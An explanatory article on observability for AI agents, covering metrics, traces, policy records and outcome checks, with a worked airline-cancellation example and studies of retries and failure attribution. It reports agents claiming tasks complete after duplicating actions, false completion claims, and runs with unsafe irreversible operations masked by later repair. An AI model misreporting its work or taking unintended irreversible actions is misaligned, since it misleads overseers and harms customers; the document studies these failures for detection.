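# Observability for AI agents: what logs, traces, policy records and outcome measures can show about a completed task

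## Four kinds of record and what each can show

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that read or change things outside the model. An airline's agent might have separate tools for looking up a booking, cancelling a seat and sending a refund. A programmer's agent usually has a tool that runs commands on a computer. Each request an agent sends to a tool is a tool call.

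A run is one attempt by an agent at one request. It starts with the user's message. The model then works out a next step from the text it has so far, makes a tool call, and receives the reply as more text. It repeats these steps until it writes a final report or reaches a limit on time or money.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agents working properly, adds a phase before this loop and another after it. In the first, many agent frameworks interpret the request and make a plan, which they keep revising during the task. The second concerns whether the work was any good, and here the survey separates completion from success. A coding agent's build process may end while the program still has bugs or lacks functions that the user required. An agent diagnosing a fault in a computer system may go through its steps without any visible problem but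 stop before finding the cause.

The user normally sees only the final report, which is the agent's own account of its work. Better evidence has to come from telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, and from any checks of the result.

### Observability and monitoring

Observability is the practice of working out what happened inside a system from what it records. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for producing such records, and its *Observability primer* describes observability as asking questions about a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings. These can include questions about problems nobody anticipated. Programmers must first write code that emits the records. By the primer's standard, they have written enough when developers can investigate a problem without adding more.

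Software usually emits these records in three formats. A metric is a number measured over time, such as errors per minute. A log is a series of time-stamped entries about single events. A trace links the events of one request in order.

Monitoring is narrower than observability. It means watching for failures that people have foreseen. For example, an engineer who expects a server to run out of memory picks a threshold and sets an alarm. Honeycomb's *Observability vs. Monitoring for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes the two by when people choose their questions, which is before the failure in monitoring but can be after it in observability. Honeycomb also claims that AI systems make monitoring inadequate, which deserves some skepticism because the company sells observability software. Its examples are fair, though. Few teams have an alarm for an agent that fetches the wrong document and answers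 from it, and every server involved would appear to be working normally while this happened.

The term "observability" comes from control theory. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, Kalman (1960) called a system completely observable if measurements of its output over a finite time are enough to determine its whole internal state. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable. Software engineers adopted the term without the theorem, and even a large store of logs may not contain the answer to a given question.

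### The four records

Observability for ordinary software developed around monitoring machines and their resources. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) argues that an operator can't tell from processor load, memory, disk and network traffic what an agent did, why it did it or whether it was allowed to. The paper calls for a record that follows the sequence from what the agent observed to the action it proposed, the policy decision, the tool that executed the action and the result. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) makes a related argument about success rates, cost and speed. If two agents fail at a task, these measures may not show that one gathered relevant evidence and ruled out explanations while the other acted more or less at random.

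*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds the model, lists what developers store in practice: every call to the model, every tool call, every read or write of the agent's memory and every branch in its decisions. The list also includes links from each action to what caused it, and summary figures such as the number of steps, the amount of text processed, the error rate and the delay. These records show in detail how the service ran and what the agent did, but the list doesn't include an independent check that the refund reached the customer.

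We can sort records into four kinds by the question people can settle with them. An operational signal measures whether the service is available, fast, free of errors and within budget. An engineering trace records the steps in one run, in order and linked to one another. A policy record states which rule software or a person applied to an action, what facts they used, and whether the verdict was to allow the action, refuse it or send it for approval. An outcome measure checks what a run changed in the world, independently of what the agent says about it. People usually make this check against the system of record, which is the authoritative database or service for the fact in question, such as the booking system for an airline seat.

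| Record | Question | Typical entry | Who or what writes it | Who uses it | A conclusion it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational signal | Is the service running properly? | Typical reply time 2 seconds; 0.3% of requests failed in the past hour | Servers and the software that watches them | Engineers on call, budget holders | That a particular run did its task |
| Engineering trace | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Tool call "cancel seat", with its input, the reply "success" and the time taken | Recording code in the agent's software and its tools | Developers, investigators after an incident | That the agent was allowed to do it |
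| Policy record | Did the rules allow this action? | Refund request; rule on refundable fares applied; fare type "refundable"; allowed | Software that checks actions against rules, or a person who approves them | Compliance staff, security staff, auditors | That the action achieved the task |
| Outcome measure | Does the required result exist? | Booking system, read after the run: seat cancelled | A separate check against the system of record | The owner of the service, whoever answers to the customer | That the result is what the user meant |

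The entries are illustrations, and real systems seldom keep the four kinds of record in separate files. Wang and colleagues print a sample log from a refund service in which several agents share the work, and it contains two of the four kinds within a few lines. A planning agent splits the request into a policy check, a refund call and a verification. A policy agent records that the customer is eligible for a refund of 1,299 because the product was defective. About a third of a second later, the refund service rejects the call because the policy agent's output lacks a required field. The eligibility entry correctly shows that the customer was entitled to a refund, but someone who read only that entry would not know that the customer hadn't been paid.

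The column on who writes the record matters for the same reason. An agent wrote the eligibility entry in that log. Wang and colleagues point out that fixed program logic generates the monitoring data in older systems, whereas in agent systems a language model may produce part of that data and introduce its own mistakes.

### Why one record cannot stand in for another

Wang and colleagues construct two cases in which a run goes wrong while its logs and traces look normal. In the first, a patient asks an agent to move an appointment and to keep the old slot until a new one is confirmed. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Each tool call may still return a success code because it did what the agent requested, and the only fault is the order of the calls. In the second, an agent handling expense claims classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity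 and reimburses it. The trace shows that the agent read a receipt, classified the expense, checked the policy and submitted a payment, all without error. The policy check did not catch the mistake because it relied on the wrong classification.

Their experiment measured a different gap, between the result of a run and the conduct that led to it. They wrote 32 small tasks in order processing, configuration management, incident recovery and data publication, and repeated each three times, for 96 samples. In 72 of these they planted a fault by altering one decision, for example making the agent select the wrong order, skip the policy check or rely on an outdated reading. They scored separately whether the final state was correct and whether the run had avoided unsafe operations. Every change to an order left a permanent audit entry, so an agent that altered the wrong order and later corrected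 it could not erase the record of the first change.

With no intervention, 25% of the runs ended in the correct state and 50% were safe. The researchers next let the agent try to repair its work whenever it failed a final check, without telling it what was wrong. Correct final states rose to 99%, but the share of safe runs stayed at 50%. An operator who looked only at outcomes would have passed nearly every run, and about half of those would have included an unsafe operation. When a monitor followed each run in progress and interrupted it at signs of trouble, 87.5% of runs were safe, and 85.4% were both safe and correct.

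These percentages don't indicate how often agents misbehave in real use, because the researchers planted the faults and used a single model. But the reason the safety figure did not change applies beyond this experiment. A repair can restore the final state but cannot undo an irreversible action, so a check of the final state can miss that action.

### Other ways of sorting

People with other purposes divide these records differently. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which concerns agents that run computer networks, sorts them by type of document and considers how far an operator should trust each. It treats written policy as authoritative but warns that the settings on the machines may have drifted from it. It gives logs, metrics and traces only mixed trust, because coverage has gaps and many systems keep only a sample of their traces. Tickets and change records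 are a separate type, valuable because they show who intended and approved a change. The paper calls each type a "partial sensor", a term that also fits the four records here.

A broader scheme comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement of an AI system after its release. They divide it into six categories:

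- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

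The categories grew out of a literature review and three workshops. In April 2025, NIST staff drafted a set of categories from 23 papers. They also gave the abstracts to three language models and asked each to propose categories, suggesting that about six should be enough, and then revised the drafts into a single set. The workshops followed in April and May, with 33 federal experts at one, 26 outside experts at another and 157 people from NIST's AI consortium at the largest. (These add up to 216, although the document gives a total of over 250.) The consortium members proposed categories before they saw the NIST draft, and then criticised it. The collection of papers grew to 87, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. This procedure does not establish that six is the right number, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap.

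NIST's operational category closely matches operational signals. Policy records supply some of the evidence for compliance, but compliance in NIST's sense includes laws and standards that no single tool call could satisfy or break. Engineering traces and outcome measures both provide evidence about functionality. Several of the records provide evidence about security, but the records of one run can't show large-scale impacts. The main difference is that NIST's categories describe a system over its working life, and a system can work as intended overall while failing the customer who wrote in this morning. The four records are evidence about that customer's run, although most operational signals are totals over many runs.

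The NIST document calls the field's best practices, validated methods and common terminology "nascent", and one workshop participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Participants also reported trouble with logs scattered across many machines and a shortage of reliable correct answers to compare a system's output with. The review covered nothing published after June 2025, but a year later Wang and colleagues still judge the metrics, logs and traces of agent systems to be often unreliable, incomplete or too poor in meaning to detect every kind of failure.

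Rao and colleagues list several gaps under human factors, including a limited understanding of user intent, meaning what the user wanted a request to achieve, including any unstated conditions. They cite Clio, a tool that the AI company Anthropic uses to study how people use its models. Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intended by a request. Whether the result of a single run is good or bad can depend entirely on that intent.

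### An invented example: the Friday flight

Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle booking changes. A customer writes, "I'm staying on in Lisbon. Please cancel my flight home on Friday and refund what you can." Her booking also covers her daughter, who is still flying on Friday.

The agent looks up the booking and asks, "Shall I cancel the Friday flight?" The customer says yes. The agent cancels both seats, refunds $412, and correctly reports that it has cancelled the Friday flight and refunded $412.

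This run left the customer's daughter without a seat on the Friday flight, though the customer never meant to take her off it. Every record of the run still looks good. The service was up and replied quickly, and each tool call returned success. The airline's rules let the customer cancel any seat on her booking, and the fare allowed the refund. After the run, the booking system lists the flight as cancelled and the payment system shows $412 on its way to her card.

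## Operational signals: is the service running

Most of the measures engineers use to monitor websites and payment systems also apply to agents. Google's chapter *Monitoring Distributed Systems* recommends four measures for any service with users: latency, traffic, errors and saturation.

Latency is the time a service takes to answer a request. Engineers usually describe it with percentiles, because an average can hide the slow cases. The 99th percentile is the time within which 99% of requests finish. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes a system that typically answers in about 50 milliseconds but takes 20 times as long for 5% of requests. An alarm on the average would miss large changes in those slow requests. If the airline agent's median latency holds steady while its 99th percentile climbs, one tool may have become slow, or the agent may be taking longer on a few unusual requests.

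Traffic is the amount of demand, such as requests per minute. A sudden drop may mean that customers can't reach the service, and a rise could come from customers repeating requests that failed. The error rate is the share of requests that fail. A jump often points to a broken tool or an expired password, but the rate could stay low when customers can't reach the service, because their requests never arrive. Saturation is how close the service is to its capacity, so a rise can warn engineers before the service slows down.

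A service-level objective is a target for one of these measures, for example that the service will answer 99% of requests within five seconds. The remaining 1% is the error budget, the amount of failure the team has agreed to accept. If a team is using up its budget too fast, it may delay new releases. Google advises every team to track correctness as well, but says reliability engineers usually aren't responsible for it, because it often depends on the data rather than the machines. An agent can therefore meet all its service-level objectives while giving customers wrong answers.

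### Measures that agents add

An agent chooses its own steps, so two runs of the same request may differ greatly in length and cost. Operators therefore also measure how much work each run took.

| Measure | What a change can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens (the pieces of text that model providers charge for) | The agent is reading longer documents, or one type of question needs far more text than the rest | Different software around the same model can multiply the count |
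| Cost per run | Prices, the choice of model or the length of runs changed | It includes runs that achieved nothing |
| Steps per run | A rise may mean that the agent is lost or can't use a tool's replies | A fall may mean that it has stopped checking its work |
| Retries | A tool or network is failing | Other software may retry without the agent's involvement |
| Loops (the same call with the same input, repeatedly) | The agent isn't making use of the replies | Polling a slow job produces the same pattern |
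| Unattended time | Users give the agent harder tasks or trust it more | A stuck agent also runs for a long time |
| Handovers to a human | The agent lacks a tool or some knowledge | A fall may mean that it guesses instead of asking |

IBM's *Why observability is essential for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that makes 50 calls for a task that should need two or three. IBM sells observability software and the example is hypothetical, but a count of calls would expose that fault. Token counts are harder to interpret. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on simulated business tasks. A run in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a program for coding agents, used about 153,000 tokens and a run in a minimal program used about 12,000, but with the same models, the two programs produced duplicate actions at similar rates.

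Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best public figures on how long an agent works unattended, in this case the company's programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

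Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in less time. Turn length rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that more capable models were not the only cause. New users let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

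The agent's own stops are a mixed group. In 35% of them Claude Code was offering the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it was asking about a vague or incomplete request. An operator who wants fewer handovers should find out which kind would disappear. (Claude itself sorted these reasons, and the data cover one product that people mostly use for programming.)

### Why healthy parts do not make a healthy run

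Suppose each tool call succeeds 99.5% of the time and a run needs 20 calls. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times:

0.995^20 ≈ 0.905

A dashboard that counts calls shows an error rate of 0.5%, but about 9.5% of the airline's 20-call runs contain a failed call. If each run made 100 calls, only about 61% of runs would have no failures. For 99% of the 20-call runs to have no failed calls, each call would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

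Failures often cluster, because one outage can break several calls in the same run, and this leaves more runs without a failure. With 20 calls per run and a 0.5% failure rate, the share of runs containing a failure must lie between 0.5% (if all 20 calls fail together) and 10% (if no run has more than one failure), so the 9.5% expected from independent failures is close to the maximum. The agent may also recover from a failed call and complete the task. But the other 90.5% of runs didn't necessarily do their tasks, because every call can succeed in a run that cancels the wrong seat.

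The cost per completed task depends on which runs the operator counts as completed. If 1,000 runs cost $0.40 each, the bill is $400. If the agent reports success in 940 of them, the cost per reported completion is $0.43. If a check against the system of record confirms only 700, the cost per verified completion is $0.57, about a third more. Suppose an engineer then trims the agent's instructions, which cuts the cost of a run to $0.35 but lowers the verified count to 600. Each verified completion now costs $0.58, slightly more than before, even though each run costs less. None of these figures includes the expense of finding and correcting the failures.

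### What a success code means

A web service's reply to a request includes a status code. Code 200 means the server handled the request, and code 202 means only that it accepted the request for later processing. A refund tool could return either code before any money reaches the customer.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the reply to the agent, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. The reply may not match the effect. For example, a service asked to update several records may return HTTP 200, the success code, after updating only some of them. *The Four Golden Signals*, a short guide to Google's measures, classes a 200 reply with incorrect content as an error, but monitoring software can count such errors only if someone has written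 a check of the content.

### The refund call that times out

Sometimes no reply comes at all. Suppose the airline's agent asks the payment service to refund $412:

1. The agent's software sends the request and starts a timer.
2. The timer runs out and the agent receives a timeout message.
3. The request may never have run. Or the service may have paid the money and the reply got lost. Or the request may still be in progress, so that the payment will happen later. The message is identical in all three cases.
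4. If the agent sends a new refund request, the customer receives $412 in the first case and $824 in the other two. If it gives up, she receives nothing in the first case.

One remedy is to look up the refund before retrying. Another is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent's software attaches to the original request. The payment service stores the key, and if a second request arrives with the same one, it returns the first result without paying again. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.)

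The table shows how many refunds the customer receives. The lookup row follows Li's analysis and assumes that lookups are up to date. The other rows follow the scoring scheme that *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses to test agents after a timeout.

| Agent's next action | Request never ran | Paid, but reply lost | Still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
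| Give up | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Look up, and retry if no refund appears | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues score whether a retry was justified separately from its outcome. If an agent retries blindly and its case happens to fall in the first column, it pays only once, but it had no evidence that it would.

Li proves that lookups alone can't close the gap in the third column. Suppose payments take λ seconds to appear in a lookup, and an agent always completes the refund within T seconds when the original request never ran, which it can do only by sending the request again. If the original request does not run until more than T + λ seconds after the timeout, the agent receives the same replies as if that request had never run. It therefore sends a second request, and the customer gets two refunds. The agent can avoid this if there is a known limit on how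 long a request can stay in progress, by waiting until the limit has passed before looking, but few services publish such a limit.

A key works only if the service supports keys, the original request included one, and the retry arrives before the service discards it.

### How agents handle the ambiguity

Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine recent models and injected faults into the simulated services. The instructions told the agents to perform each action exactly once. When a reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. After Li changed the services to accept a key on every action that needed one, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% in the models tested. The agents reported the task as completed in 90%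 of the episodes with duplicated actions.

Li's test of automatic retries shows that an agent's dashboard measures can improve while its work gets worse. Many software libraries resend a failed request without reporting the failure to the agent. With automatic retries on, the average run fell from 1.7 to 0.7 simulated minutes and from 15,500 to 10,800 tokens, and a human operator's time fell from 0.6 minutes to almost nothing. Nearly every operational measure improved because the software resent requests without checking first, but the share of episodes in which every action was done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

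Idempotency keys don't help when the service ignores them. In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply was lost on tasks they could otherwise do, they recovered in only 46.7% of trials. Simple retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials, and attaching keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 test services supported them. On those three, keys eliminated duplicates.

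Models can also use the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna the valid original key and, in some trials, an invalid second key. Luna chose the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the other one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose the valid key every time. It seems safer to let ordinary software store the original key and attach it to every retry.

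*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which some steps may already have happened. The researchers wrote 20 simulated tasks and listed the hidden situations consistent with each task's opening evidence, which gave 37 cases. A controller could look something up, act, wait, reverse a step or hand the task to a person. A shared safety check blocked actions that could break a rule in any situation still consistent with the evidence. The researchers certified a run as complete only if the goal was safely met in every such situation, even after pending requests had finished.

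A planner that searched several moves ahead completed 28 of the 37 cases, and so did three simpler controllers. The researchers then had two language models each run the 29 cases not used in a pilot, once with the planner's advice and once without, making 58 pairs. With the advice, certified completions rose from 9 to 30 and false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76.

The planner had help that a real airline would lack, including a full list of the possible outcomes of each future attempt. The researchers had also developed it on the same families of tasks, and all of the net gain came from eight of the 19 families. They didn't test advice from the simpler controllers, so the experiment supports giving models explicit recovery advice, but not using this planner in particular. Some cases had no safe solution. In one, the action had succeeded, but the controller couldn't confirm this because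 the service offered no lookup. The correct final status was "unknown", which a dashboard with only "success" and "failure" can't show.

### The Friday flight on the dashboard

The airline run had none of these problems, and nobody had to take over from the agent. It appears in the day's totals as another reported completion at a normal cost.

The daughter's lost seat could still affect the dashboard later. When her mother finds out and contacts the airline, traffic will rise by one request, and the agent may hand the case to a human. Unless someone links the two conversations through the booking number, the dashboard will still count the first run as a success.

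## Engineering traces: what the agent did

A dashboard can count the airline agent's tool calls, but an engineer needs the trace of the run to learn which seats the agent cancelled and what it had read beforehand.

### How a trace is built

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, with its name, start time and end time. All the spans in a trace share a trace identifier, and each has its own span identifier. Every span except the root, which is at the top of the trace, also records the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. Software can use these identifiers to rebuild the run as a tree, even if the spans arrive late and from different machines.

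A span can also hold attributes, which are labelled facts such as the model's name or the number of tokens. Its events are time-stamped notes about something that happened during the operation, such as an error message. A status field marks operations that ended in an error.

Google published this design in 2010 when it described Dapper, its system for following one request through the many servers that helped answer it. Most of today's tracing tools descend from Dapper.

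A tool often runs on another machine, where the software can't match a request to a run unless the request identifies the run. The agent's software therefore adds the trace identifier and the current span's identifier to each request. Web requests carry both in a standard header called `traceparent`. The tool's software copies the trace identifier onto its own spans and records the caller's span as their parent. Engineers call this context propagation. It works the same way when an agent hands part of a task to a subagent, another agent working under its direction. If a program along the way drops the header, the subagent's spans start a new trace, and the main trace shows none of the subagent's work between the request and the reply.

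A parent link records which operation started another, but not which information led to a decision. When the airline's agent looks up a booking and then cancels a seat, neither tool call is the parent of the other. An engineer has to read the contents of both calls to learn that the cancellation relied on the lookup.

### The Friday flight as a trace

The customer sent two messages, her request and her "yes". Suppose the airline's software starts a new trace for each message and gives both traces the same conversation identifier. The record of the run might look like this, with child spans indented under their parents:

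```
Conversation C-5521

Trace A: first message
invoke_agent booking-agent               2.8 s
├── chat model-x                         1.1 s   1,900 tokens in, 40 out
├── execute_tool look_up_booking         0.4 s   no error
│   └── booking system: read             0.3 s   status 200
└── chat model-x                         1.2 s   2,300 tokens in, 15 out

Trace B: second message
invoke_agent booking-agent               4.9 s
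├── chat model-x                         1.0 s   2,350 tokens in, 70 out
├── execute_tool cancel_seat             0.5 s   no error
│   └── booking system: write            0.4 s   status 200
├── execute_tool cancel_seat             0.5 s   no error
│   └── booking system: write            0.4 s   status 200
├── chat model-x                         0.9 s   2,500 tokens in, 35 out
├── execute_tool send_refund             0.7 s   no error
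│   └── payment system: write            0.6 s   status 200
└── chat model-x                         1.2 s   2,600 tokens in, 45 out
```

The lines for the booking and payment systems appear only because both systems received and used the trace identifier. An attentive engineer might notice that `cancel_seat` ran twice. But the tree doesn't show whose seats the agent cancelled or what it had asked the customer, because it contains only what the usual conventions record by default.

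### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are agreed names for spans and attributes that let engineers search traces from different products in the same way. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. The span for invoking an agent has a client version, for an agent that runs as a separate service, and an internal version, for an agent inside the same program.

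OpenTelemetry covers calls to the model in a separate document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. It recommends naming each span after the operation and the model, as in `chat model-x`. It also requires an error type if the call failed and a conversation identifier if one is available.

By default, these spans record details of the operation, such as its type, the provider, the model, the token counts and any error. They leave out the instructions, messages, and tool inputs and outputs, which can be very long and often contain personal or confidential data. A team that wants this content has to opt in, for example through the setting `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` in OpenTelemetry's Python software. If the airline had opted in, the trace would include the two passengers that the lookup returned, the exact question the agent asked and the passenger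 named in each cancellation.

The conventions are still changing. According to a history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 required a tool span's name to include the tool's name. Greptime also reports that the project stopped recording every message as a separate event because long conversations produced so many events that engineers found them painful to search.

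In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved the conventions to their own repository. Their status was still "Development" in August, and the repository had no official release as of August 21, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry. The project's Python helper library for generative AI was still in beta when OpenTelemetry (2026) released a new version on October 23.

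Span names can also differ between products, because the specification lets AI systems and frameworks set their own format. OpenTelemetry tells makers of older tracing software not to switch to the new conventions by default. One company's traces may therefore contain both `gen_ai.system` and `gen_ai.provider.name`, and a search for only one will miss spans that use the other. Vendors add rules as well. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier on every span in a conversation, while the specification requires one only where it is available.

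### What engineers do with a trace

Engineers often start by comparing a failed run with a good one. Suppose another customer with two passengers on her booking asks to cancel "my flight", and the agent asks whether she means both seats or only hers. The two traces are the same until the agent's question, so the engineer would look there first. The difference is only a clue, because a model can word things differently or call its tools in another order without causing harm. One remedy is to collect many runs of the same task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FAMAS, a method that replays a failed task repeatedly and analyses the resulting traces statistically.

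Replay means running the agent again from a chosen step, perhaps with one thing changed. If the engineer rewrites the question to mention the daughter and the run then goes well, the original question probably contributed to the failure. Replay requires the exact text the model received before, so a list of spans isn't enough. It also requires tools that are safe to run again, since replaying the refund against the real payment system could pay the customer twice. The engineer can use the tool replies recorded in the first run, but if the agent makes a new call, there is no recorded reply to return, and the engineer needs a test copy of the airline's systems.

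### Finding the responsible step automatically

Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating this search. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. An algorithm had assembled most of these systems, each for a single question.

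They defined the responsible step with a thought experiment. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action at step t with a correct one, let the later steps follow from it, and call the new run τ′(t). The error at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′(t)) = 0

If several errors pass this test, the earliest is the answer. Three experts applied the definition to the logs, which took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

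Zhang and colleagues then gave language models the same job. In one method the model read the whole log at once, in another it read one step at a time until it found a mistake, and in a third it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

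### Results in 2026

The scores were low partly because the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from such logs. They built their own dataset, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs and system settings. A debugging agent that could search these full traces found the responsible agent in 65.9% of runs and the exact step in 30.3%. Step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without the inputs and settings. Chen and colleagues kept the outputs in these tests, but OpenTelemetry spans omit both message inputs and outputs by default, so a team that keeps the defaults should expect even more trouble finding the cause of a failure.

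Replay helped less than full traces did. It let the debugging agent rerun the system from a suspected step and test alternatives, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

Another approach is to check each step against explicit rules. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) generates these checks from the tools' specifications, any written policy and the run itself. In one run, a shopping agent said that 11 T-shirt options were available, but a check that counted them in the tool's reply found a different number. A language model then reads the list of violations and picks the step at which the run became unrecoverable. On 39 failed retail tasks from τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, this method found the exact step 42.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for an adapted Who&When method. It reached 36.4% on 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent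 system. On a system for diagnosing faults in cloud services it reached 82.5%, but the median run there had only three steps. These results come from the best of several configurations for each dataset, so a developer who must choose one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

Methods for finding the step that caused a failure are less accurate on long runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. Five existing methods, all using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When logs but in only 3% to 13% of these longer runs. The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole gap. The paper's own method retrieves suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. It found the step in 24.1% of runs and the responsible role in 51.1%, although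 always naming the most common role for each type of task would have scored 40.3%. Stronger models did slightly better on a sample of 200 runs, where the method found the step in 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

Much higher figures come from errors that researchers planted. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model to rank the steps of a run by the words and word fragments in them. It found the exact step 88.5% of the time on Who&When Pro, a dataset of planted errors, but only 27.1% of the time on the natural failures in TraceElephant. The planted runs are short, with about six recorded steps each compared with 27 in TraceElephant, and picking a step at random would find 31% of the planted errors. Duan and colleagues also tested the model on agent software it hadn't trained on, which is much like the position of a developer with a new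 agent system. There it found the step in 49.0% of runs, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%).

| Test | Failed runs | Correct agent or role | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best scores in 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and replay | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Barke and colleagues, retail tasks | 39 | 66.7% | 42.7% |
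| Barke and colleagues, Magentic-One | 44 | 71.2% | 36.4% |
| LongRCA Bench, long runs | 1,140 | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural failures in TraceElephant | 218 | not reported | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues, natural failures from Who&When | 126 | not reported | 37.5% |
| Duan and colleagues, planted errors | 6,257 | 85.1% | 88.5% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the datasets, models and scoring rules differ. *CatchBench* (2026), a test of when agent failures can be caught, warns against ranking even scores that all come from Who&When. Some studies use all 184 logs and count an answer as correct only if it gets both the agent and the step right, while *CatchBench* uses 126 of the logs and scores only the step.

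For natural failures, these tools are most useful for narrowing the search, since an engineer could read the highest-ranked steps first. On the 126 Who&When runs, the three steps that Duan and colleagues' model ranked highest included the right one 77.8% of the time, compared with about 35% for three steps chosen at random.

### What counts as the cause

The studies also disagree about which step counts as the cause of a failure. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and a second agent assigned to check facts misses it. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. LongRCA Bench blames the step that introduced the invented fact, as long as the error was still uncorrected when the run ended.

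The Friday flight raises the same difficulty. A better question from the agent would have saved the daughter's seat, so the vague question is the decisive error by the Who&When definition. But the agent could still have noticed the second passenger after the customer said yes. If the airline can't restore a cancelled seat, the failure became inevitable only when the agent cancelled hers, so Chen and colleagues' definition selects that step. An engineer might reasonably fix both the question and the cancellation step.

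People disagree even when they share a definition. On the LongRCA runs that more than one person labelled, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Experts later settled the disagreements and removed 60 runs for unresolved ambiguity or poor labels. Because the labels are this contestable, a score of 24.1% is better than it looks, but a team should still treat a single named step as a suggestion.

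### Why the first visible error is often not the cause

An agent can make a bad decision and keep running, whereas an ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, notes that the consequences of an agent's bad decision may become visible only many steps later. In LongRCA Bench, runs continued for a median of 48 steps after the step responsible for the failure, and 28.4% of runs continued for more than 100.

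In one of these runs, an agent in a travel-planning system recorded the nightly price of lodging as the price for two nights. Later checks corrected an arithmetic mistake in the budget for food and activities but left the wrong lodging price in place. An engineer searching the trace for signs of trouble would first find the arithmetic mistake, which the system had already fixed.

AgentRx misidentified the cause of failure in a Magentic-One run. The agent in charge had wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned the rest of the work around it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request, and AgentRx named the filter as the cause. The block was real and easy to find in the trace, but the run had already gone wrong with the assumption about the PDF.

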